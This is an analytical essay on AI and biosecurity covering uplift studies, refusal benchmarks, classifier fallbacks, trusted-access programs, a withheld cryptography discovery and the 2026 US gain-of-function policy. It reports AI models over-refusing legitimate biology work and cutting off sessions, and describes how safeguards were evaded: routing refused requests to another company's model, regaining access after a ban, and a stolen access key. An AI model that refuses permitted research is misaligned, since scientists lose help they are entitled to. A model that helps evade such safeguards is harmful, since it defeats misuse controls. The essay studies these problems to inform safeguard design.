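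Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without models. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, though the novices still got most answers wrong.

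On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models also did better than experts without them. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, the novices scored 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may explain some of the gap. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which means many participants were not getting the best available help.

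Models made no measurable difference on one set, a long virology task in which participants without them scored slightly higher. The researchers suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper for the task. If so, the published paper already contained most of what a model could add, and refusing to answer would have withheld very little. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

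Among participants with models, 89.6 percent gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce this kind of use. But that figure comes mostly from software that analyzed participants' written comments, and it includes people who met no safeguard or didn't mention one they met, as well as people who got past one easily. Only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under a stricter safety designation than its earlier models. The 89.6 percent figure is good evidence that safeguards in mid-2025 seldom got in the way of these tasks, but it does not measure how well they worked against people they were meant to stop.

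Zhang and colleagues also think that a plausible but wrong answer may deter people more than a refusal does, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. That is probably true of a determined attacker. But this approach would also give wrong information to every researcher whose harmless question the filter flagged by mistake, and those researchers would have no reason to ask for help.

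### Novices at a laboratory bench

Answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab. Over about three days, each had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

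That apparently large effect could easily be luck, because the study had only ten participants. If the model had made no difference and the same four people had succeeded, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the model group about 26 percent of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the work a pilot and recommend that later studies focus on where and how a model helps, since people and laboratories vary too much for formal significance tests to be very useful.

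*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, to work with or without AI models over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Participants used a harmless virus in five tasks that together modeled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off.

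The trial's main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task in the analysis that included every participant.

This null result does not rule out a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the model cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had expected 40.4 percent of the model group and 18.8 percent of the others to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

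Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they designed after the trial. They estimate that using a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group succeeded. The results make a very large gain unlikely for novices using those models, but a modest one is plausible.

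### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues probably disagree because their tasks differed. The age of the models does not explain this, since both groups used models from much the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

The expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and described it in the right words, whereas a novice at a lab bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and judge the reply. Hong and colleagues found that this was hardest in a task that involved assembling DNA, where models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

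Some problems were hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a person's hands. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one. While preparing the Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

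A single hard step can also limit an entire experiment. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a novice has a 5 percent chance of completing one of them by hand. If a model guarantees success on the other nine, the project still succeeds only 5 percent of the time, though a test that scored each step separately would show a large gain. A model could therefore have little effect on completed projects for years, then a large one once it helps with the hardest step.

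Both laboratory studies used models that are now more than a year old, and neither included experienced biologists, who could recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The result is a reasonable estimate of what novices could do in 2025, and probably too low for novices now.

### Testing a model with its safeguards on

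The trials compare a model with the internet, but a developer considering a filter needs a different comparison. Let *U* be a person's chance of completing a harmful project with the unguarded model, *G* the chance with the guarded one, and *A* the chance with the best alternative, including other companies' models and open weights. Someone who meets a filter can use whichever option is better, so the filter lowers the chance of success by

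*U* − max(*G*, *A*).

Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 20 percent with the unfiltered model (*U*) and 6 percent with the filtered one (*G*). If the best alternative gives a 5 percent chance, the filter lowers the attacker's chance by 14 percentage points. If an open model gives an 18 percent chance, the same filter lowers it by only 2. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why uplift measured against the internet alone can exaggerate what one company achieves by refusing, since it measures what models add as a group.

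Measuring *G* is difficult too. Mahato (2026) argues in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* that a refusal rate leaves out most of what matters. His framework separately records how often a system interferes with legitimate questions, how much more often it interferes with risky questions on the same topics, and which part of the system interfered. He also asks what information remains in the answer the user receives.

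The source of an intervention matters when someone builds a biology assistant on another company's model and adds a filter. Mahato writes the final result as

*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*)*D*.

Here *P* is 1 if the company's own system refuses and 0 otherwise, and *D* is 1 if the added filter intervenes and 0 otherwise. When *P* is 1, the second term is zero, so the added filter gets no credit for a request it never handled.

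This changed the result of one of his tests. Two of six combinations of model and filter met his standard for interfering with risky questions more than harmless ones. Both used the same Claude Opus model, whose refusals alone produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between risky and harmless questions. One filter reduced that gap by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged, so anyone who looked only at the final refusals would have wrongly credited the filters for the gap.

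Legitimate users were often refused answers. On 104 new pairs of questions, the same combinations still stopped more of the risky ones, but they also stopped more than 20 percent of the harmless ones, the limit Mahato had set. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1 percent of another set of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 refused none. Anthropic's much lower refusal rates are measured across all its traffic, most of which has nothing to do with difficult biology.

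Establishing how much dangerous information remains in an answer is even harder. A model may add a warning or remove a sentence and still give most of that information. Mahato tried using other AI systems to judge this, but in a test of 7,200 judgments, none that scored all his criteria together met his standard for reliability. He therefore does not claim that the filters removed dangerous content or reduced biological risk. His tests also involved no human participants.

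A better trial would combine his method with a laboratory study. Separate groups of novices would use the guarded model, the unguarded model, the best open model, or only the internet. The researchers would record what each person could do afterward and how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. The trial would be expensive, and Hong and colleagues' experience suggests it would need easier tasks or far more than 153 people. But it would estimate the quantity a developer is trying to reduce.

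### A discovery that two companies withheld

Uplift trials concern knowledge that somebody already has. AI models now also make discoveries, and developers have to decide what to do with dangerous ones. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months.

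The joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on its website, does not name any affected system. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They believe the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

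This is close to traditional publication control. As with the H5N1 papers, the main arguments are about how much time withholding gains and what people can do with that time.

On the favorable reading, this case resembles a software flaw with a patch, in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, because defenders have a remedy and need time to install it. Newer post-quantum cryptography standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

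Some outside specialists support this kind of caution. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a finding threatens systems in use. But Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, objects to slowing the research itself, because cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it.

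Days earlier, on November 30, Anthropic had made a different choice. After first sharing them privately, it published other AI findings about lattices, a type of mathematics on which some post-quantum encryption relies. According to Goldwasser, the new attack would need an astronomical amount of quantum computing resources to threaten systems in use. Publication therefore let other mathematicians check the findings without giving attackers anything they could apply soon.

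A method is harder to keep secret when people must be warned to protect themselves against it. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards and told them which kinds of encryption to look for. That same day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the algorithms on the NSA's list with those missing from it. He concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used family, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. He also inferred that the attack did not need a quantum computer.

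The companies have not confirmed this, and Valsorda may be wrong. But if he is right, the public learned within hours roughly where the weakness was, and a research group with a capable model would know where to start. The government could hardly have avoided this risk, since operators can't replace the right systems without knowing which ones they are. Vaguer warnings have drawbacks too. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting messages, when even security experts struggled to judge the danger, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

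### How soon someone else will find it

Less reassuringly, two companies made their discoveries separately and at about the same time, so a third may be close. Goldwasser doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of AI laboratories, and the companies acknowledge in their statement that labs outside the United States are also doing research.

Two discoveries are too few to estimate how long the secret will last, and nobody knows how many others have tried and failed. The companies do not say whether they found the same weakness, and they have withheld the dates that would show how far apart the discoveries were. They also have similar models and were both testing them for this ability, so a group with fewer resources might take much longer.

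A simple calculation shows why the number of capable groups matters. Suppose that *n* other groups are looking, that each would take *T* months on average, and that each is equally likely to succeed in any month. The chance that none has succeeded after *t* months is

exp(−*nt*/*T*).

From the announcement to the end of June 2027 is about seven months. If a group takes 24 months on average to find the secret, the chance that it lasts that long is 75 percent with one group looking and 23 percent with five. These waiting times are guesses. The formula also assumes that the groups are independent and their abilities constant. In fact, models are improving everywhere at once, and a published hint helps every group that reads it. Both of these facts make a long delay less likely.

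Moving to new encryption protects future messages but not copies that somebody has stored. Valsorda notes that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. To protect those messages, the method for breaking the old encryption would have to stay secret for as long as their contents are sensitive, which could be decades.

Publication control also depends on screening individual queries, because withholding a method would do little good if customers could ask a public model to find it again. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so they don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The drug company that withheld its list of toxic molecules had no comparable control over the software other people used. But Anthropic and OpenAI cannot control other developers' models, and once an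 open model can repeat the discovery, no filter will prevent it.

Withholding this finding is still worth doing because defenders can change more systems with each month of delay, but its value depends on them using that time. A delay would be worth less for a biological discovery with no countermeasure on the way, unless attackers also faced some other obstacle.

### Guarding materials

An attack on encryption needs only a method and computers, but someone with complete instructions for making a pathogen still has to obtain biological material, equip a laboratory and carry out the work without ruining it or becoming infected. Some people therefore argue that governments should concentrate on these physical steps and worry less about what a chatbot explains.

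DNA synthesis screening is the clearest example. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each sequence with known dangerous ones, ask who the customer is, and refuse the order. The check works the same way whether the customer learned the sequence from a model, a journal or a colleague. The company can also hold a suspicious order while a specialist examines it, which a chatbot's classifier can't do. Screening leaves scientific discussion open, so a student can ask how a virus spreads without anyone having to guess why.

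Laboratory safety rules also reduce accidents by people who mean no harm, which withholding information from attackers does not do. Existing rules on who may possess certain pathogens apply even to someone who needs no instructions.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing when they look unhealthy. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider it one of the main barriers for novices who might try to make a biological weapon. The large laboratory trial supports their view. About 95 percent of the people with unfiltered models failed to complete the central tasks, even though the researchers had supplied a working laboratory and the materials and had simplified some tasks. An attacker would have to manage without this help and also connect the steps into a single project, which the trial did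 not require.

But how much people rely on tacit knowledge can change without a government decision. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it seemed to depend on mentoring. Yet 55.3 percent of participants without models succeeded, compared with 68.8 percent of those with models. Among participants who attended regularly, 62.5 percent succeeded without models and 79.7 percent with them, a statistically significant difference. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Models seem to have supplied some of the skill, and the rest was less tacit than the researchers had thought.

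Newer tools are designed to convey what the text conversations in that trial conveyed badly. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system from a team at Stanford and Princeton. A camera in a pair of goggles tracks the wearer's hands, and the display warns the wearer before they make a mistake. The system is meant to train scientists quickly, which would help ordinary laboratories. If it works as intended, a novice will no longer need to recognize that something is going wrong or know how to ask about it. Nobody in either laboratory study had this kind of help, so the results of those studies may underestimate what such a system could add.

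Screening also has weaknesses, as Microsoft's redesigned proteins showed. It fails if a customer can find a supplier that doesn't screen, just as a refusal fails if another chatbot answers. Governments can address these weaknesses by requiring every supplier to screen and by paying for better software, but they have no comparable way to keep laboratory skills difficult.

Physical controls and filters also stop different people. A novice who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot will probably fail in the laboratory or have trouble obtaining materials, so for now it matters less if a filter fails to block the answer. A trained biologist may already have the skill, a laboratory and an account with a DNA company. For that person, not having the answer could be the main obstacle. The published laboratory trials recruited only novices, so they do not measure how much a model would help a trained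 biologist.

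## Judging the request or the person who makes it

A trained biologist could do more with a dangerous answer than a novice could, but is also more likely to have a good reason for asking. Two virologists, one working on a vaccine and the other for a weapons program, might send a model the same question. A funding agency could often tell them apart by who they are and what their projects are for, but an AI developer that knows neither has to treat them the same way.

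### Sending almost all of biology to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted nearly every biology request to a weaker model. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at first (HLTH, 2026) and Opus 5 later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this deliberately. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon help that was unavailable anywhere else, and building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People in other fields got the model sooner as a result, but the restriction mostly affected biologists.

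Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that the launch drew a swift backlash from AI researchers who learned that Anthropic was rerouting questions about biology and chemistry. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. One observer joked that the model wouldn't explain how babies are made, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*.

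In August Anthropic replaced the classifier. The original blocked many requests that were very likely harmless to catch the dangerous ones that resembled them. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it could give clinicians more support.

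Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the improvement more narrowly, as 85 percent fewer interventions on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. A toxicologist may therefore have noticed little difference. The figure also does not measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, although Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches them.

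Better training can probably eliminate only some of the remaining false positives. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier could interpret a question about either subject perfectly and still have no way to determine what the person intends to do with the answer.

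### How three benchmarks score refusals

Three other research groups published tests of biology refusals in 2026, and their results support Mahato's objection to judging safeguards by refusal rate alone.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of protein-design questions. Each set applies the same task to three proteins: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. In May 2026 the researchers put all 141 questions to 19 models, five times each, and had three other AI models classify the answers. Refusal rates among the 19 models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

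Suppose that one model refuses 90 percent of the questions in every version, while another refuses 5 percent of the harmless version, 30 percent of the middle one and 80 percent of the riskiest. Their overall refusal rates are 90 percent and about 38 percent. The first looks more cautious, but it cannot distinguish a human protein from a toxin. Weidener and colleagues measure this ability with Youden's *J*, which is the refusal rate on risky questions minus the refusal rate on harmless ones:

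*J* = *R*(risky) − *R*(harmless).

The first model scores 0 and the second scores 0.75. Among the real models, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions but was no better at detecting the risky questions.

A count of refusals also misses partial help. Half of the 18 leading models sometimes answered the riskiest questions with a caution and then gave some of the help anyway. Weidener and colleagues included another 15 questions that every model should refuse, and three models failed even those.

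False positives are especially disruptive when a scientist uses a model to run a long series of automated steps, because one refusal can end the run. If each of ten steps has a 5 percent chance of a refusal, about 40 percent of runs will fail to finish.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work, using 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. They tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused more of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

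The combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the safeguards reacted mainly to vocabulary. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had analyzed anything. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, blocked 40 percent of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4 percent. When asked to judge tasks instead of performing them, GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected between 14.5 and 19.6 percent of the hazardous ones, up from 13 percent. The improvement was small, and the filters let through too few tasks to establish it firmly.

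The researchers made the comparison hard on purpose. They kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while many of the routine ones contained them, so a filter that relies on vocabulary was bound to do badly. The results show that such filters are easy to mislead, but not how often they fail on ordinary traffic. The routine tasks can be compared directly with publication control because each came from published work, so a model that refuses one is stricter than the journal that published it.

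The two benchmarks also differ on what a model should refuse. The riskiest group in *RefusalBench* includes a request to design a protein that binds to a toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* classifies a very similar request as routine, because researchers design such proteins to develop antivenoms. Either classification could be right, depending on who is asking.

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, allow for this by recommending different answers for different users. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions, varying the tone, length and directness so that a model could not rely on alarming words. They then sorted the questions into three sets:

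| Set | Questions | Anonymous user | Verified researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Related, harmless biology | 144 | Answer | Answer |

A model that followed these recommendations exactly would refuse 73 percent of the questions if an anonymous user asked them and 46 percent if a verified researcher did. A developer that knows nothing about its users therefore can't achieve both rates.

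### The chikungunya application

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report, describes the proposed work as gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property. The subject was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months, and the researchers were interested in its ability to spread and evade immunity. Their work could have contributed to vaccines and treatments but also made the virus more dangerous.

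The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated further because of who was involved. The text suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military research institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that supplied AI models to dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services. Many of them were virologists with civilian or military affiliations. The platform could send a request to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse it.

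Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit documents describing its results. Those documents emphasized functions the altered virus had lost, whereas the original application had concerned functions it might gain.

A funding reviewer would have known much more than Anthropic from the start, with access to the complete application, the applicants' names and publications, and details of the laboratory. The reviewer could also have asked about the military institute's role or made safety measures a condition of funding. But the grant was state-sponsored, so a reviewer working for that state would have been less independent than Anthropic and might not have objected to the military connection, or might have welcomed it.

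The affiliation mattered because it made one explanation of an ambiguous project more likely, but it was weak evidence, since military institutes also develop vaccines. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so treating affiliation as proof of bad intent would have been wrong in most cases.

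Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers in its own report intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims. Withholding these details seems fair to the scientists, but it prevents outsiders from checking the company's interpretation.

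Other cases in the report show how little an account may reveal about the person using it. One account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not intervene, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two other researchers worked on toxins largely without interruption. The classifiers on the models they used were meant to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons.

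*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that none of the biology cases involved Fable or the Mythos models. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities was through programs for trusted users. It sells access to such programs, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the toxin cases support it, because a stricter classifier would have blocked legitimate drug research along with any malicious work.

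### How trusted access would work

Trusted access means giving vetted people or institutions capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, sets out a general version in five steps:

1. The developer and outside experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by risk, dividing a broad subject such as work with a dangerous pathogen into smaller parts.
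2. They choose a check for each category. Basic knowledge needs none, a moderately risky category might need proof of identity, and a riskier one might need a government biosafety certificate.
3. As the model writes an answer, the system determines which category the answer falls into.
4. The system looks up whether the user has passed the check for that category.
5. If so, the user gets the answer. If not, the system refuses and explains which check the user would have to complete. In doubtful cases it can keep more detailed records and review the answer before releasing it.

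Wybitul argues that verification would clearly make a model more useful for requests it currently refuses, because legitimate users could get verified and receive an answer. Verification would also make it harder to split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, because the system would refuse the ambiguous parts to anyone without credentials. But that means withholding some answers that anyone can get today. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. That average is more reassuring for the developer than for microbiologists, who would ask a large share of those questions.

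The gain in usefulness may still come with some loss of safety. Imagine that 10,000 people ask about a restricted subject and ten of them intend harm. Refusing everyone stops all ten but turns away 9,990 legitimate users. If a check admits 90 percent of the legitimate users and 10 percent of the attackers, 8,991 legitimate users and one attacker get answers. That trade may be excellent for a moderately useful laboratory technique but terrible for information that could let one person start an epidemic. *BioTIER* therefore withholds its most dangerous category even from ordinary verified researchers.

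Anthropic has a simpler system with two main levels, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. In September, alongside version 5.1, it announced a Life Sciences Verification Program developed with the US government. Approved scientists would use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, and all its other safeguards would stay in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants but limited access to US organizations, and said it was working with the government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. Researchers have been able to apply to use the current model since November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

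Wybitul considered training a separate model for each level of access, so that the public version would not contain the restricted knowledge, but thought it impractical to maintain so many models. Anthropic avoids this problem by changing only the safeguards. Fable therefore contains everything that Mythos does, and a jailbreak of its classifiers could expose what the verification program is supposed to protect.

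The program matters most to scientists if the restricted model is much better than the fallback. In laboratory tests, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent. But on a newer protein-design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6. For this kind of task, someone whose request went to Opus would lose little unless Opus's own safeguards intervened. An attacker would also lose little, so a fallback without strict safeguards gives less protection as the weaker models improve.

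### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting can confirm that someone is a virologist at a real institute, but not what that person will do with an answer. It also favors the people most able to use a dangerous answer. Vetting might not have stopped Biopreparat's scientists, since they had genuine qualifications and most would have sincerely described their work as peaceful.

Supporters of trusted access can reply that insiders are easier to hold responsible than anonymous users, because insiders have given their names and investigators can match those names to the 30 days of traffic that Anthropic keeps by default. Insiders also face whatever safeguards the program leaves on.

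These replies are reasonable, but they depend on someone recognizing a suspicious request from a person whose job involves similar requests. Biology oversight reviews the project as well as the scientist. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wrote the H5N1 papers, could have passed any identity check, and the advisory board still had to consider what their results would enable. Tiered access to the protein project's dataset also required applicants to explain their intended use. A verification program could do the same for a model by approving a described project and looking into requests that fall outside it. That would be harder than approving access to a dataset, because nobody knows in advance what the model will be asked or how it will answer.

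Stolen credentials are a more immediate problem, because a thief gets the access without being vetted. In one cybercrime case in Anthropic's threat report, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A key to an account with fewer biology restrictions would be more valuable. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior.

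Many companies, however, don't want an AI developer to keep their confidential data. Anthropic has proposed running automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review. This could work well against a thief, because the customer also wants to find the thief. It would work less well against an insider whose colleagues do the reviewing, and worse still if the institution itself had directed the dangerous work.

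### Researchers without the right credentials

Trusted access can also exclude people who have done nothing suspicious. A scientist at an American university may have a biosafety office, a government certificate and an administrator to fill in the application. An independent researcher may have none of these, and some countries don't issue an equivalent certificate. Laboratories in poorer countries often study the diseases that circulate there, so a program that admits only US organizations leaves out some of the people with the most urgent questions. Redaction failed in the H5N1 case partly because of the same difficulty.

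Wybitul recommends that developers work with regional authorities and approve applicants individually where certificates are unavailable. This would help, but it takes staff and judgment, and people with few institutional connections are the hardest to check. Other kinds of support can be open to more people. For example, Anthropic limits its team plan for scientists to the heads of academic or nonprofit laboratories and their groups, but lets any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in usage credits per project. The credits do not remove the biology restrictions.

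Excluded scientists would get the same answers as if the developer refused everyone, so a supporter could also argue that they are no worse off. But they would have to compete for grants and discoveries with colleagues who have a better model. If most well-connected scientists can get verified, the developer may also hear fewer complaints about false positives and have less reason to improve the public version.

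Verification reduces privacy even for those who pass. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* that Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June 2026 to require government ID scans and selfies from some Claude users. Wybitul warns that linking real identities to requests creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A biologist's questions may reveal an unpublished idea, and a list of named people who ask about pathogens would be useful to a hostile government or anyone recruiting experts.

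Scientists who can't or won't get verified can use another company's model. Some models in *RefusalBench* hardly ever refused, so switching may be enough for many projects, which makes exclusion less harmful. But a rejected attacker can switch too, and the platform in the chikungunya case had already automated this.

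## Who decides what is withheld and who answers for mistakes

When a company diverts a biologist's question or rejects an application for trusted access, it applies rules it wrote itself. The government sets the rules for publicly funded biology and enforces them mainly through grants. In July 2026 the United States made those rules much stricter.

### The July 2026 policy

The White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 20 and released it on July 28. It replaces the 2024 policy and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, some of which agencies could previously fund after extra review. The ban covers research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes.

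These nearly match the seven categories the biosecurity advisory board adopted in 2007, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread. The last category now mentions only eradicated or extinct agents and no longer new ones, but the policy separately covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The 2012 policy applied such a list to only 15 pathogens and toxins, whereas the new one covers any biological agent that can cause disease or other harm.

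| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially produce one of the seven outcomes | Allowed if an independent body finds that it does not meet the definition of dangerous |
| Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after the agency assesses the threat and the local oversight |

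Researchers applying for federal money must attest in writing whether their work falls into either gain-of-function category. If it might, a review body at their institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits, much as under the 2024 policy. If the agency is considering funding the project, they also draft a plan to keep the research from becoming dangerous. One independent body serving all the agencies reviews the case, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation. It can review emergency and national security projects within 30 days.

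If a funded project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years over a failure to report or a false attestation. Agencies must also make compliance material to payment, which exposes violators to liability under the False Claims Act.

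The ban does not apply to privately funded research, but an institution that receives federal life-science money must annually report any such research in the two gain-of-function categories.

The policy gives journals only mild advice. They "should consider" procedures for reviewing potentially dangerous research, and editors "could consider" examining such manuscripts more strictly than usual. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes making the agent. A scientist could therefore publish a design tool without violating the policy, but could not get federal money to make the most dangerous agents it designs. The White House plans to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

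### Reactions to the policy

Even some people who wanted stricter rules think the policy is too vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has advocated tighter controls, says agencies could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the government intends to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the policy treats some work as dangerous even though scientists did it under existing safety rules, and says that stopping this work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

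The text supports Lipsitch's complaint. It never defines "substantial risk", and it gives the deadline for agency guidance as 120 days in one place and 180 in another. It lets agencies fund potentially dangerous research after review, but its definition of the required mitigation plan excludes any plan for carrying out such research.

NIH's earlier suspension of 40 projects, in 2025, also shows how much research a broad definition can cover. About half of the projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute. Some of the others study antibodies and have no direct connection to a pathogen.

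NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argues that some research is too risky to pursue and that institutions should be accountable for identifying it, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, describes the White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research as a single, clear replacement for several complex ones, and says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that it isn't meant to impede publication.

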